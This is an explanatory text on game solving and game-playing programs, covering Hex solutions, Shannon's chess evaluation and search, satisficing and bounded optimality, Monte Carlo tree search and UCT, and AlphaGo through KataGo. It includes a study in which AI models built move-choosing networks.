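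Researchers have solved the following boards with methods like these and versions of proof-number search. The last column shows how many times the solver program called its main function to solve the central opening, according to Pawlewicz and Hayward.

| Board | Openings solved | Year | Computing time | Calls for central opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | all | 2003 | up to 9.6 days per opening, where recorded | 68 |
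| 8×8 | all | 2009 | 4 days | 19,554 |
| 9×9 | all | 2012 | up to 110 days per opening on 24 threads | 912,352 |
| 10×10 | the central one | 2013 | 63 days on 24 threads | 5.8 billion |

The times come from different machines, and the 7×7 computation used a much older program than the one that made the 68 calls. *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) reports that researchers had by then found four winning openings on the 10×10 board. The 11×11 board is still unsolved.

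On that board, Nash's argument proves that Black can win after starting with a single stone, but the explicit strategies found so far require Black to start with two. Philip Henderson and Ryan Hayward described the first of these strategies. Their method works on an *n*×*n* board if Black starts with *k* stones and 6*k* − 1 is at least *n*, so it would require four stones on a 19×19 board.

In *On 3-terminal positions in Hex*, Demer and Selinger (2025) found another two-stone strategy for the 11×11 board. The position was too large for a solver to check efficiently, so they divided it into two regions and had a solver check each region together with a small position that stood in for the other.

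In 1981, Stefan Reisch proved that Hex is PSPACE-complete on *n*×*n* boards. Like the theorems about Go, this result concerns arbitrary positions, so it doesn't rule out a simple winning strategy from the empty board.

Bridg-It, a closely related game, is much easier. Players draw lines between neighbouring dots of their own colour, lines may not cross, and each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Like Hex, it has no draws, but a fast algorithm can determine the winner of any position. Demer and Selinger compare the games by translating both into networks of points that the players colour. Each point belongs to at most two links in Bridg-It and at most three in Hex, and this small difference is enough to make the general problem PSPACE-complete.

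### How short can a description of perfect play be?

Exhaustive search is a short description of perfect play, but it is usually too slow to use. It is harder to determine how short a description can be if a player must also be able to use it quickly.

The winning strategies for the counter game and the 3×4 Hex board can each be described in one sentence. For other games, the known solutions are very large, such as the 89.6-gigabyte table for Connect Four and the 237 gigabytes of endgame databases used for checkers. These sizes don't rule out shorter solutions.

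Solutions for 7×7 Hex vary widely in size. The University of Alberta page lists the proof tree found for each opening. The tree for the winning opening f2 has only 99 nodes and takes up about a kilobyte. The central opening also wins, with a tree of 1,257 nodes, and so does g4, with 2.76 million nodes and about 20 megabytes. A player needs only one winning opening, so the small tree is enough for someone who also knows how to complete the guaranteed connections where it stops. According to *Solving Hex*, by Arneson, Hayward and Henderson, Jing Yang solved 17 of the 7×7 openings by hand in 2001, using 40 reusable patterns that filled 12 pages.

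*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, November 2026) tested how much of perfect play can be reduced to compact rules. In the study, the AI model Claude Sonnet 5 constructed neural networks for games of increasing difficulty. A neural network computes its output from its input using many numbers called weights. Programmers usually set the weights by training the network on examples, but Claude Sonnet 5 derived them from the rules of each game. The finished networks choose a move without any search.

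Most of the networks rank moves by a list of conditions, such as completing a line or blocking the opponent's line. For small games, the AI model could also solve the game completely and add a table of exceptions for positions where the conditions pick the wrong move. The size of this table shows how much of perfect play the conditions miss. Garrido Merchán checked that these six networks play perfectly:

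| Game | Positions | Exceptions stored |
|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles of up to 7 | 512 | 0 |
| Connect Four on 4×5, three in a row wins | 104,399 | 751 (0.7%) |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 (1.8%) |
| Othello on 4×4 | 45,387 | 2,537 (5.6%) |
| Dots and Boxes, four boxes | 4,095 | 556 (13.6%) |
| Wythoff's game, two piles of up to 7 | 64 | 57 (89%) |

In Nim, a player removes one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move loses against correct play when every column contains an even number of 1s. Piles of 3, 5 and 6, for example, are 011, 101 and 110, with two 1s in each column.

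Wythoff's game has two piles and also allows a player to remove the same number from both. Its losing pairs also follow a formula. They are the whole-number parts of *nφ* and *nφ*², where *φ* is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and *n* is 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first four are (0, 0), (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 7). Because *φ* is irrational, no network of the fixed size and type used in the study can compute the formula for piles of every size, so the AI model stored a move for each winning position. An ordinary program could compute the formula in a few lines, so the length of a description depends on which operations it may use.

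The number of exceptions also depends on who builds the network. Another model, Claude Opus 5, built a network for Dots and Boxes with different conditions and needed only 367 exceptions. Garrido Merchán therefore treats the table sizes as upper limits, and proves only for Wythoff's game that the number of exceptions must keep increasing with the size of the game.

The compact rules failed in two chess endgames where a king and a rook, or a king and a queen, have to checkmate a lone king. When checkmate was possible on the next move, the networks found it 84.9% of the time with the rook and always with the queen. But in full games against the most troublesome defence, they won only 0.57% with the rook and 9.13% with the queen. Many of their moves were reasonable by the conditions in the list but brought checkmate no closer.

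Claude Opus 5 also built versions with the full solution of each endgame stored in the weights. These forced checkmate in at most 16 moves from all 175,168 positions with the rook, and in at most 10 moves from all 144,508 with the queen. Such a network can therefore contain perfect play, but the AI models found it only by solving the endgame first and storing the answers. A short description may still exist. Chess beginners learn a simple method for winning with a king and rook, although they look a few moves ahead when they use it.

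The networks for full-size Connect Four and Othello had no table of exceptions, because these games have too many positions. Against players who moved at random, they won more than 99% of games in Connect Four and about 87% in Othello. Against programs that searched four plies ahead in Connect Four and three in Othello, they lost all 1,600 games. Claude Opus 5's network for Connect Four did better, winning 27% of its games against a four-ply search.

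## Chess: choosing a move without searching to the end

A program that looks only a few plies ahead usually stops before the game ends, so it needs a way to judge the positions where it stops. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, worked out how to do this for chess, and most chess programs still follow his outline.

### Shannon's evaluation formula

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position. One move by each player then gives about 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each player gives about 10^120. At a million games per second, a computer would need about 3×10^106 years to go through them all. (Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is correct but far below this figure.) He also considered it impractical to store the right move for every position, because the table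 would need about 10^43 entries.

Shannon proved, by an argument like the one for Go without komi, that White could force at least a draw if players could pass. Real chess does not allow passing, and nobody has proved the same result for it.

For the real game, Shannon replaced the exact value of a position with an estimate, which programmers call an *evaluation function*. His example subtracts Black's total from White's for each feature of the position, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds the results:

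value = 200*k* + 9*q* + 5*r* + 3(*b* + *n*) + *p* − 0.5*w* + 0.1*m*

Here *k*, *q*, *r*, *b*, *n* and *p* are the differences in kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. *w* is the difference in weak pawns, which Shannon lists separately as three kinds, and *m* is the difference in legal moves. The king's weight of 200 is larger than all the others combined, so checkmate outweighs everything else. Chess players traditionally use the weights given for the other pieces, and Shannon described the 0.5 and 0.1 as rough guesses.

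An exact evaluation would only classify a position as won, drawn or lost. In Shannon's example, two perfect players look at the pieces, and before the first move either one resigns or they agree to a draw. For players who make mistakes, a position with an extra queen is much easier to win than one with an extra pawn, even if both are wins in theory. The formula's finer scale reflects this difference.

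### A two-ply example

Suppose White is considering three moves, and Black has two replies to each. Material is level, and Black has one more weak pawn than White. The three middle columns show White's total minus Black's after each reply, with material already weighted. The last column applies Shannon's formula.

| White's move | Black's reply | Material | Weak pawns | Legal moves | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
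| Queen takes a protected pawn | Pawn takes queen | −8 | 0 | −10 | −9.0 |
| | King moves | +1 | 0 | +6 | +1.6 |
| Rook moves to an open column | Rook opposes it | 0 | −1 | +1 | +0.6 |
| | Pawn advances | 0 | −1 | +4 | +0.9 |
| Queen offers a trade | Queen takes queen | −9 | −1 | −10 | −9.5 |
| | Queen retreats | 0 | −1 | +8 | +1.3 |

Black chooses the reply with the lower value, so White's moves are worth −9.0, +0.6 and −9.5, and White should move the rook. With a one-ply search, White would have taken the pawn, because the search evaluates the board after White wins the pawn but before Black takes the queen.

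The two-ply search misjudges the trade in a similar way. It stops just after White loses a queen, before White can take Black's queen on the next ply. Suppose taking it leaves material level and gives White five more legal moves than Black. The value is then 0.5 + 0.5 = +1.0, so offering the trade was White's best move.

Shannon therefore wanted programs to apply the formula only in quiet positions. He proposed that a program keep searching while any piece is attacked by a less valuable one or has more attackers than defenders, and in certain positions with a check. It would look at least two moves ahead but no more than about ten. Programmers now call this kind of extension *quiescence search*.

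A depth-limited search can still misjudge a position. Suppose White's bishop is trapped, and Black will capture it just before the search reaches its depth limit. White can first attack Black's queen with a pawn that Black can safely take. This uses up two plies and pushes the loss of the bishop past the limit. The search counts only the lost pawn, so the program chooses that line and then loses the bishop as well. Hans Berliner, an American chess master and programmer, named this the *horizon effect* in 1973.

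### Every move, or only the promising ones

Shannon described two kinds of program. A *type A* program examines every move to a fixed depth. At a depth of three moves by each player, it must examine about a billion positions, so even at a million positions per second it would take more than 16 minutes to choose a move. A *type B* program follows forceful lines until they reach a quiet position and ignores moves that look pointless.

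The type B plan was closer to how people play. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, had asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. In one experiment, the master considered only 44 positions, in 16 lines of play up to nine plies long. To imitate this selection, Shannon suggested scoring each move by how forceful it is, with high scores for checks, captures and attacks, and raising the score a move needed to be considered as the search went deeper. This method can miss a strong move that looks bad at first, for example because it leaves a piece where the opponent can take it.

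According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, most programmers preferred type B until the 1970s, when faster computers and better search methods made type A programs stronger. Alpha-beta search was important here because it saves work without guessing which moves can be skipped. Most later programs are closer to type A but also use some selection.

### Satisficing

Shannon wanted a "tolerably good" player but did not say how good that was. Economists faced a similar question about people, who also have to decide before they can examine every option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American economist Herbert Simon objected to theories that assume people can calculate which option is best. He suggested that they look for an acceptable one instead. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide that $15,000 is enough and take the first offer that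 reaches it. Simon later called this *satisficing*. The minimum acceptable result, here $15,000, is the *aspiration level*.

Chess was one of Simon's main examples. In the position above, a player who is content with +0.5 and considers the rook move first will play it, without discovering that the queen trade is worth +1.0. A player who insists on +2 will reject all three moves and then have to lower the standard. The choice therefore depends on the standard and on the order in which the player considers the moves.

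There is evidence that people choose chess moves this way. *Complexity and Satisficing* compares a satisficing model with models in which players choose the move that seems best. In the satisficing model, players consider moves one at a time, misjudge complicated ones more often, and take the first that seems good enough. The two kinds of model differ on how the complexity of the available moves affects what people choose. Hundreds of millions of moves by experienced players matched the satisficing model's predictions and contradicted those of the other models.

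Simon's idea describes how people choose, but does not establish what standard they should set. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian reviewed the idea and pointed out that researchers had calculated the best aspiration level for certain problems, but had not considered whether a differently designed decision-maker would do better.

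### The cost of thinking

One way to set the standard is to weigh the benefit of further thought against the time and effort it takes. In 1971, the British statistician I. J. Good defined *type II rationality* as getting the best expected result after accounting for that time and effort.

Suppose a chess player believes that another minute of thought has a 10% chance of producing a better move, which would raise the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. On average, the extra minute would add 2 points. If having a minute less for the rest of the game would take away 3 points, the player should move now.

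But this comparison also takes time. A program searching a game tree would have to decide which position to examine next, and finding the most useful one can be harder than choosing a move. If the program also had to weigh the time that decision takes, it would face another decision of the same kind, and so on. According to Russell and Subramanian, Good's own procedure for chess avoided this difficulty by being simple, but it was far from optimal.

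### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to compare complete programs instead of individual moves or decisions about what to think about. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in the same circumstances. In symbols, the best program is

*l*_opt = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), taken over all programs *l* that machine *M* can run,

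where **E** is the set of situations the program may face, with their probabilities, and *V* is the program's average result.

A chess program that runs alpha-beta search to the end of the game would eventually find a perfect move, but it would run out of time and lose every tournament game. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them must have the best average result in tournament games against a given population of grandmasters. Matching that result is always possible, because the standard considers only programs that the machine can run and counts the time they spend choosing what to compute.

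A smaller example shows how the best program depends on the deadline. Russell and Subramanian consider three decision rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When time runs out, the program gives the best answer it has finished, or scores nothing if it has none. The next table compares a deadline of exactly 8 seconds with one that is equally likely to come at any time within 10 seconds.

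| Program | Deadline at 8 seconds | Random deadline within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 5-second rule | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7-second rule | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The 7-second rule is best when it is certain to have enough time. With the random deadline, it finishes in three cases out of ten, so its average is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is lower than the 5-second rule's average.

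With only three rules, one can try every combination, but for chess the definition gives no way to find or recognize the best program. Russell and Subramanian do not identify that program, and their proofs cover only very simple systems, such as a mail sorter that has to read one address before the next letter arrives. They also define a looser standard, under which a program only has to do as well as the best one when the program is given a machine that is faster by some fixed factor.

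The result also depends on the opponents. The best program against one group of grandmasters may not be the best against another, or against an opponent who studies it for weaknesses.

### Why one mistake can ruin a guarantee

A strategy's *guarantee* is its worst result against any opponent. A perfect strategy guarantees the game value. In a game that can only be won or lost, a strategy that wins against all opponents but one has the same guarantee as a strategy that always loses.

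In the counter game with a pile of 21, the first player wins by always leaving a multiple of four. Suppose the first player follows this rule except with seven counters left, when the player takes one instead of three. The player could face any of 16 pile sizes and handles 15 of them correctly, but an opponent who knows about the mistake can win every game. With eight counters left, the opponent takes one, the first player takes one, and the opponent takes two, which leaves the first player facing four counters in a lost position.

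An opponent who moves at random takes one counter from the pile of eight only a third of the time, and may then fail to exploit the mistake. If the first player takes one counter whenever no winning move is available, the random opponent wins just one game in 27. The strategy wins about 96% of its games against random play, even though it is guaranteed to lose against perfect play.

So we cannot use a guarantee to tell an almost perfect strategy from a hopeless one in a game of this kind, and anyone who calls a program "nearly perfect" needs some other measure.

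In games that end in a score, the size of a mistake is the number of points it loses. On a 5×6 Go board, Black can win by 4 points. If Black's first move leads to a position where Black can win by only 2, the move has lost 2 points. Adding up these losses shows how far a player fell short of perfect play, but this requires the exact values of the positions, or estimates from a stronger program, which may be wrong.

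Another measure is the error rate, the share of moves that make the result worse. It works for games without scores, but it depends on which positions people test. The player above chooses the wrong move at one of 16 pile sizes, but it faces that size in a third of games against a random opponent.

The most common measure is the result against a stated set of opponents, usually expressed as an *Elo rating*, after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

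1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a score of 64%, and 200 points to 76%. Elo ratings do not require exact values or a stronger program. But they measure how players compare with one another, and not how close any of them is to perfect play. A program with the highest rating in the world may still lose every game to an opponent who has found the right weakness.

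### How much deeper search helps

Researchers have used Elo differences to measure how much a chess program gains from looking further ahead. In 1982, Ken Thompson, an American computer scientist, reported matches between versions of the chess machine Belle that differed only in search depth. In each match, one version searched one ply deeper than the other, at depths from three to eight plies. Each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, with no sign that the gain shrank as depth increased.

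*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collected the later experiments of this kind, in which four other programs gained between 195 and 232 Elo points per ply. But most of the matches consisted of only 16 or 20 games. With the usual margin of error, a score of 75% over 20 games is consistent with a true scoring rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, or an advantage of about 40 to 480 Elo points. Heinz calculated that a match would need at least 1,000 games to show reliably whether the gain was shrinking.

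Heinz then ran such matches with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. These are the results of the version that searched one ply deeper:

| Search depths in plies | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56% | 31% | 13% | +159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 55% | 36% | 10% | +169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 49% | 40% | 11% | +137 |
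| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 44% | 45% | 11% | +118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41% | 48% | 10% | +112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38% | 51% | 10% | +101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 36% | 52% | 12% | +84 |

Each extra ply still helped, but the gain at the greatest depth was half the gain at the second-smallest. As the gain shrank, the deeper version won less often and drew more often, but it did not lose more often. This would be expected if perfect play in chess leads to a draw and both versions were making fewer decisive mistakes, though the experiment does not prove this. Heinz tested only one program, and an extra ply may give a different gain against other opponents than against another version of the same program.

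Deeper search also kept changing the programs' choices. In a 1997 test of the program Crafty on 347 positions, each additional ply between 9 and 14 changed the preferred move about 15% to 17% of the time. Heinz later found a similar rate in another program at depths up to 16. Some of these changes must have made little difference, since each additional ply added less strength than the one before but changed the move about as often.

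The gains from faster computers also shrank. According to *the new chess world champion* (2014), a blog post on the program Komodo, people estimated around 2004 that doubling a program's speed added 50 Elo points. Ten years later the estimate was closer to 30.

### Games in which deeper search hurts

Around 1980, Dana Nau, an American computer scientist, proved that looking further ahead makes a program play worse in a large class of artificial games.

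In a simple model of how this can happen, every position has two legal moves, and a position is won for the player to move if at least one of them leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose each position at the end of the tree is won for the player to move with probability 61.8%, independently of the others. Then the same share of positions is won at every level above, because 1 − 0.618² = 0.618.

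Now suppose an evaluation function wrongly classifies 10% of positions, at random and equally often at every level. A program can apply it directly to the current position, or search first and apply it to the positions where the search stops. This is how often the program misjudges the current position:

| Search depth in plies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements | 10.0% | 11.7% | 14.1% | 16.0% | 19.3% |

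Minimax can magnify evaluation errors. Both moves from a lost position lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the evaluation wrongly scores either of them as lost for the opponent, the search scores the current position as won. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, almost twice the original error rate of 10%. A one-ply search judges won positions more accurately, with an error rate of 7.1%, but this improvement is too small to offset the extra errors in lost positions.

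Chess differs from this model in ways that favour deeper search. Positions a few moves apart usually have similar prospects, so their results are not independent. Evaluations also tend to become more accurate further along a line of play, because captures and threats play out and some lines end in checkmate. Nau found that deeper search no longer made decisions worse in an artificial game where each move added or subtracted a point and the final total decided the winner, so that neighbouring positions had similar results. Deeper search therefore helps in chess partly because nearby positions are related, and minimax alone does not guarantee a benefit.

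### Chess engines and endgame tables

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By 2014, the chess program Komodo was rated nearly 3300 on several lists. The highest rating any person had reached was 2882, although the lists for computers and people are not exactly comparable. People no longer have a realistic chance against the best chess programs, even when the programs run on a phone.

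These programs still combine alpha-beta search with an evaluation function, but the function is now a neural network instead of a handwritten formula. Stockfish, a leading free program, added a small network in 2020 and removed the last of its handwritten evaluation in 2024. The network learns its weights from many positions and is small enough for the program to evaluate millions per second.

Programs don't need to estimate who is winning in positions with few pieces. *Endgame tablebases*, which programmers compute backward as they do the databases for checkers, contain the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, including the two kings. There are about 423 trillion of these positions, and a compressed set of tables takes up roughly 18 terabytes. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves if one ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture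 or pawn move.

A chess game starts with 32 pieces, so these tables cover only the end of the game. Chess remains unsolved, and nobody has proved whether White can force even a draw from the starting position. Unlike checkers, chess has no compulsory captures, so players can keep most of their pieces on the board for a long time.

### Why fixed formulas failed in Go

Shannon's method depends on a quick estimate that is right often enough. In chess, counting the pieces is a good start, because a player who is a rook ahead usually wins. Go has no comparable estimate, because all stones are alike and their value depends on whether they will survive.

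In the corner example from the rules of Go, Black's six stones are safe, but if Black adds a seventh by filling an eye, White can capture them all. A formula that counts stones would rate the position with seven stones higher for Black. Programmers tried adding other features, such as liberties, eyes and influence over nearby empty points. But whether a group lives often depends on a long sequence of moves or a single stone on the other side of the board, so a formula using these features has to predict an outcome that would otherwise take a deep search to find.

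Quiet positions are also harder to find in Go than in chess, where a program can often reach one by following a few captures. In Go, several groups may be unsettled at once for much of the game, and resolving one fight can take dozens of plies and change the others.

Go programs also could not make up for a poor formula by searching deeply. Four plies contain 810,000 lines of play in chess, with 30 moves per position, and 3.9 billion in Go, with 250 moves per position. In December 2014, people still had "some breathing room" in Go, according to *the new chess world champion*. By then, the best Go programs had stopped relying on handwritten formulas and were estimating positions by playing out random games.

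## Go programs from random sampling to KataGo

A computer can get a rough idea of which stones will survive by playing the game to its end instead of using a formula. In a *random playout*, a program picks moves at random for both players until only eyes are left to fill, and then counts the score. Most dead stones have come off the board by then, so counting is easy. The program averages the results of many playouts to estimate how good the position is for each player.

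### Random playouts

*Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) describes a program for the 9×9 board that knew very little about Go except the rules. It used simulated annealing, a method from physics that looks for a good solution by making random changes, many at first and fewer later. The program ranked the possible moves for each player, played games that followed the rankings with some random swaps, and then ranked each move again by the average result of the games that contained it. It counted a game whether the player had made the move first or fiftieth, because computers in 1993 were too slow to sample each first move separately. Later programmers found that they could leave out the annealing and average the results of random games.

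The random players need one extra rule, which is never to fill their own eyes. Without it, even a group with two eyes could die.

Playouts are less reliable when a group depends on precise play. In a seki, for example, a random player soon fills a shared liberty, which is not an eye, and loses the stones. The averages are also noisy. If Black wins half of all playouts from a position, a sample of 100 will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about 0.5.

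More playouts reduce the noise, but they can't correct for the fact that random opponents don't punish mistakes. The two-ply tree used earlier to explain minimax shows the problem:

| Max's move | Results of Min's three replies | Average | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7, 6 | 6.0 | 5 |
| B | 2, 9, 8 | 6.3 | 2 |
| C | 3, 8, 6 | 5.7 | 3 |

If Min replies at random, B has the best average, although it is the worst move against a good opponent.

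### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006, the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom combined playouts with a tree that grows where the results look most promising. His program, Crazy Stone, used an early form of *Monte Carlo tree search*. In its usual form, the search repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves through the stored tree until reaching a position that is not yet in it.
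2. Add that position to the tree.
3. Finish the game with a random playout.
4. Record the result at every position along the path.

When the time runs out, the program plays the move that it has sampled most often.

At Min's turns, the first step more often selects the replies that have been good for Min. In the example, it soon sends most of the samples for B to the reply worth 2. If 90 of the first 100 samples go there and five go to each other reply, B's average is 2.65, well below A's. The program still computes only averages, but they move toward the minimax values as the samples concentrate on the best replies.

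### The UCT rule

The search must not concentrate too soon, because a good move may lose its first few playouts by bad luck. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, two Hungarian computer scientists, adapted a rule for gamblers who have to choose among slot machines with unknown odds. Their method, *UCT* (short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), chooses the move with the highest value of

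average result + *C* · √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of samples that have passed through the position, *n* is the number that chose this move, and *C* is a constant set by the programmer. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose a position has had 100 samples, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and *C* is 1:

| Move | Samples | Wins | Average | Bonus | Total |
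|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Side | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Centre | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

The next sample goes to the centre, which has the worst average but also the fewest samples. If it loses, the centre's total falls to 0.92 and the search samples it again. If it loses again, its total falls to 0.87 and the search samples the side next. With *C* set to 0.5, the corner would have had the highest total from the start (0.74, against 0.70 and 0.64).

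Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's estimates approach the minimax value as the number of samples grows without limit. UCT would therefore eventually find perfect play in any finite game, but alpha-beta search would too.

### Why UCT can take so long

In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) used a tree in which the best path looks bad until its end to show how slow this can be. In a version with five choices, stopping at the first gives 0.8, and stopping at the second, third or fourth gives 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, respectively. The fifth choice is between 1 and 0, so the best plan is to keep going and then take the 1.

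Until the search finds that last result, continuing looks at least 0.2 worse than stopping at once. With *C* = 1, UCT gives a move that looks 0.2 worse only about 330 of its first million samples, and about 520 of its first billion. At the second choice, the search again sends most of those few hundred samples to the option that looks better, and the same happens at the third and fourth. The number of samples needed at each step can therefore grow exponentially with the number needed at the next.

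Coquelin and Munos measure the cost by *regret*, the amount by which the sampled results fall short of the best one. They also analysed a modified UCT that explores more. It does better in the worst case, but its regret can still grow like e^(e^*D*), where *D* is the depth of the tree. This expression is about 1,600 for a depth of two and 10^64 for a depth of five. (The real figures also involve constant factors.)

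This is a worst case, and in most Go positions the search finds earlier evidence that a move is good. But Go contains long traps, such as the full-board win on 3×7 that MIGOS found only at a depth of 39 plies.

### How well programs played before 2016

Sampling made Go programs much stronger. According to *Monte Carlo Go*, a chapter in the GNU Go manual, MoGo used UCT to become the first program to beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap. The weaker player puts handicap stones on the board before the game begins, and nine is a very large advantage. In a 2014 IEEE Spectrum article, Go researchers wrote that skipping evaluation altogether had worked best and might be enough to crack the game.

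By 2015, the best programs played at the level of strong amateurs. Pachi, the strongest open-source program, ran 100,000 playouts per move and was ranked 2 dan on an online Go server, where amateur dan ranks run from 1 to 9. These programs used patterns learned from expert games to narrow the tree and to choose more sensible moves in the playouts, which were no longer entirely random. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap, and many people expected that to take another decade.

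### AlphaGo: networks trained on human games

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind that added two kinds of neural network to Monte Carlo tree search. A *policy network* gives each legal move a probability of being a good choice, so the search can concentrate on a few moves. A *value network* estimates who will win, so the search doesn't have to rely only on playouts.

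DeepMind trained the first policy network on 30 million positions from human games to predict the player's move. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly in games not used in training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. DeepMind then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to make the winning side's moves more likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

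DeepMind first trained the value network on complete human games. Consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone and have the same winner, so the network memorized games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the training positions.

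One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts with the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. The search gave equal weight to the value network and to a fast playout. This combination won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. The search used the original policy network to suggest moves, although the improved one was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suspect that human players choose a wider range of promising moves, which gives the search more good options to explore.

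Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by 5 games to 0. It examined thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue did in its chess match against Kasparov. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1.

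### AlphaGo Zero: one cycle of self-play

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its single network, which takes a position and outputs a probability *P* for every legal move and a value *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The search has no random playouts and evaluates positions by *v* unless a line reaches the end of a game.

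Training begins with random weights, so at first the network's outputs are meaningless. It then repeats a cycle with three parts.

**Search.** For each move of a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in all. Each simulation follows the stored tree to a new position, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages along the path. At every step, it chooses the move with the highest value of

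average result + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*).

As in UCT, *N* counts the simulations through the position and *n* those that chose the move. The bonus now also depends on *P*, so the search starts with the moves that the network recommends. The next table uses the three moves from the UCT example, with their averages converted to the new scale, invented values for *P*, and *c* = 1.1:

| Move | *P* | *n* | Average | Bonus | Total |
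|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.60 | 60 | +0.20 | 0.11 | +0.31 |
| Side | 0.35 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.12 | +0.12 |
| Centre | 0.05 | 10 | −0.40 | 0.05 | −0.35 |

UCT gave the next sample to the centre, while this formula gives it to the corner.

**Games.** The program plays 25,000 games in this way. For the first 30 moves of each game, it chooses each move at random, with probability proportional to the move's number of simulations, so that the games differ. After that, it plays the move with the most simulations. It adds noise to *P* at the start of each search, so that the search may still try moves that the network wrongly rates as poor. For each position, it stores the share of simulations that each move received and, once the game is over, the winner.

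**Training.** The network's weights then change so that its outputs get closer to the stored data. Suppose that the network gave three moves the probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and a value of +0.2 to the position. The search gave the moves 1,200, 300 and 100 simulations, which are shares of 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625, and the player went on to lose, which counts as −1. The error to reduce is

(−1 − 0.2)² − (0.75 ln 0.50 + 0.1875 ln 0.30 + 0.0625 ln 0.20) = 1.44 + 0.85 = 2.29,

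plus a small penalty for large weights. The second part would fall to its minimum of 0.70 if the network's probabilities matched the shares exactly. A single game is weak evidence about one position, but over millions of positions the errors in both directions partly cancel out.

After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better data for training the next network.

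After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It learned ladders, which human beginners learn early, only late in its training. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting professional moves but much weaker as a player.

### The share of positions that the search examines

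Each simulation adds at most one position to the tree, so 1,600 simulations cover about one in 10^167 of the legal positions on the standard board. All the searches during training also covered only a tiny fraction. In a longer run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, each limited to 722 moves. At 1,600 simulations per move, these games required at most 3.4×10^13 evaluations. This is fewer than the roughly 10^14 positions that Schaeffer's team searched to solve checkers, although each evaluation by a large neural network takes far more computation.

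The network can use so few positions because it applies what it learned from one position to similar ones, whereas an exact solver can reuse a result only where it can prove that the result still holds.

### KataGo: the same method with less computation

AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general version of the program, used about 41 years of processor time on Google's specialized chips to learn Go. DeepMind had deliberately kept the method simple, which left a lot of room for improvement. David Wu, an American programmer and amateur Go player, improved on it in KataGo, which has been free to download since 2019. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo trained for 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, using about 1.4 processor-years. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, which had used 74 processor-years on the same type of chip.

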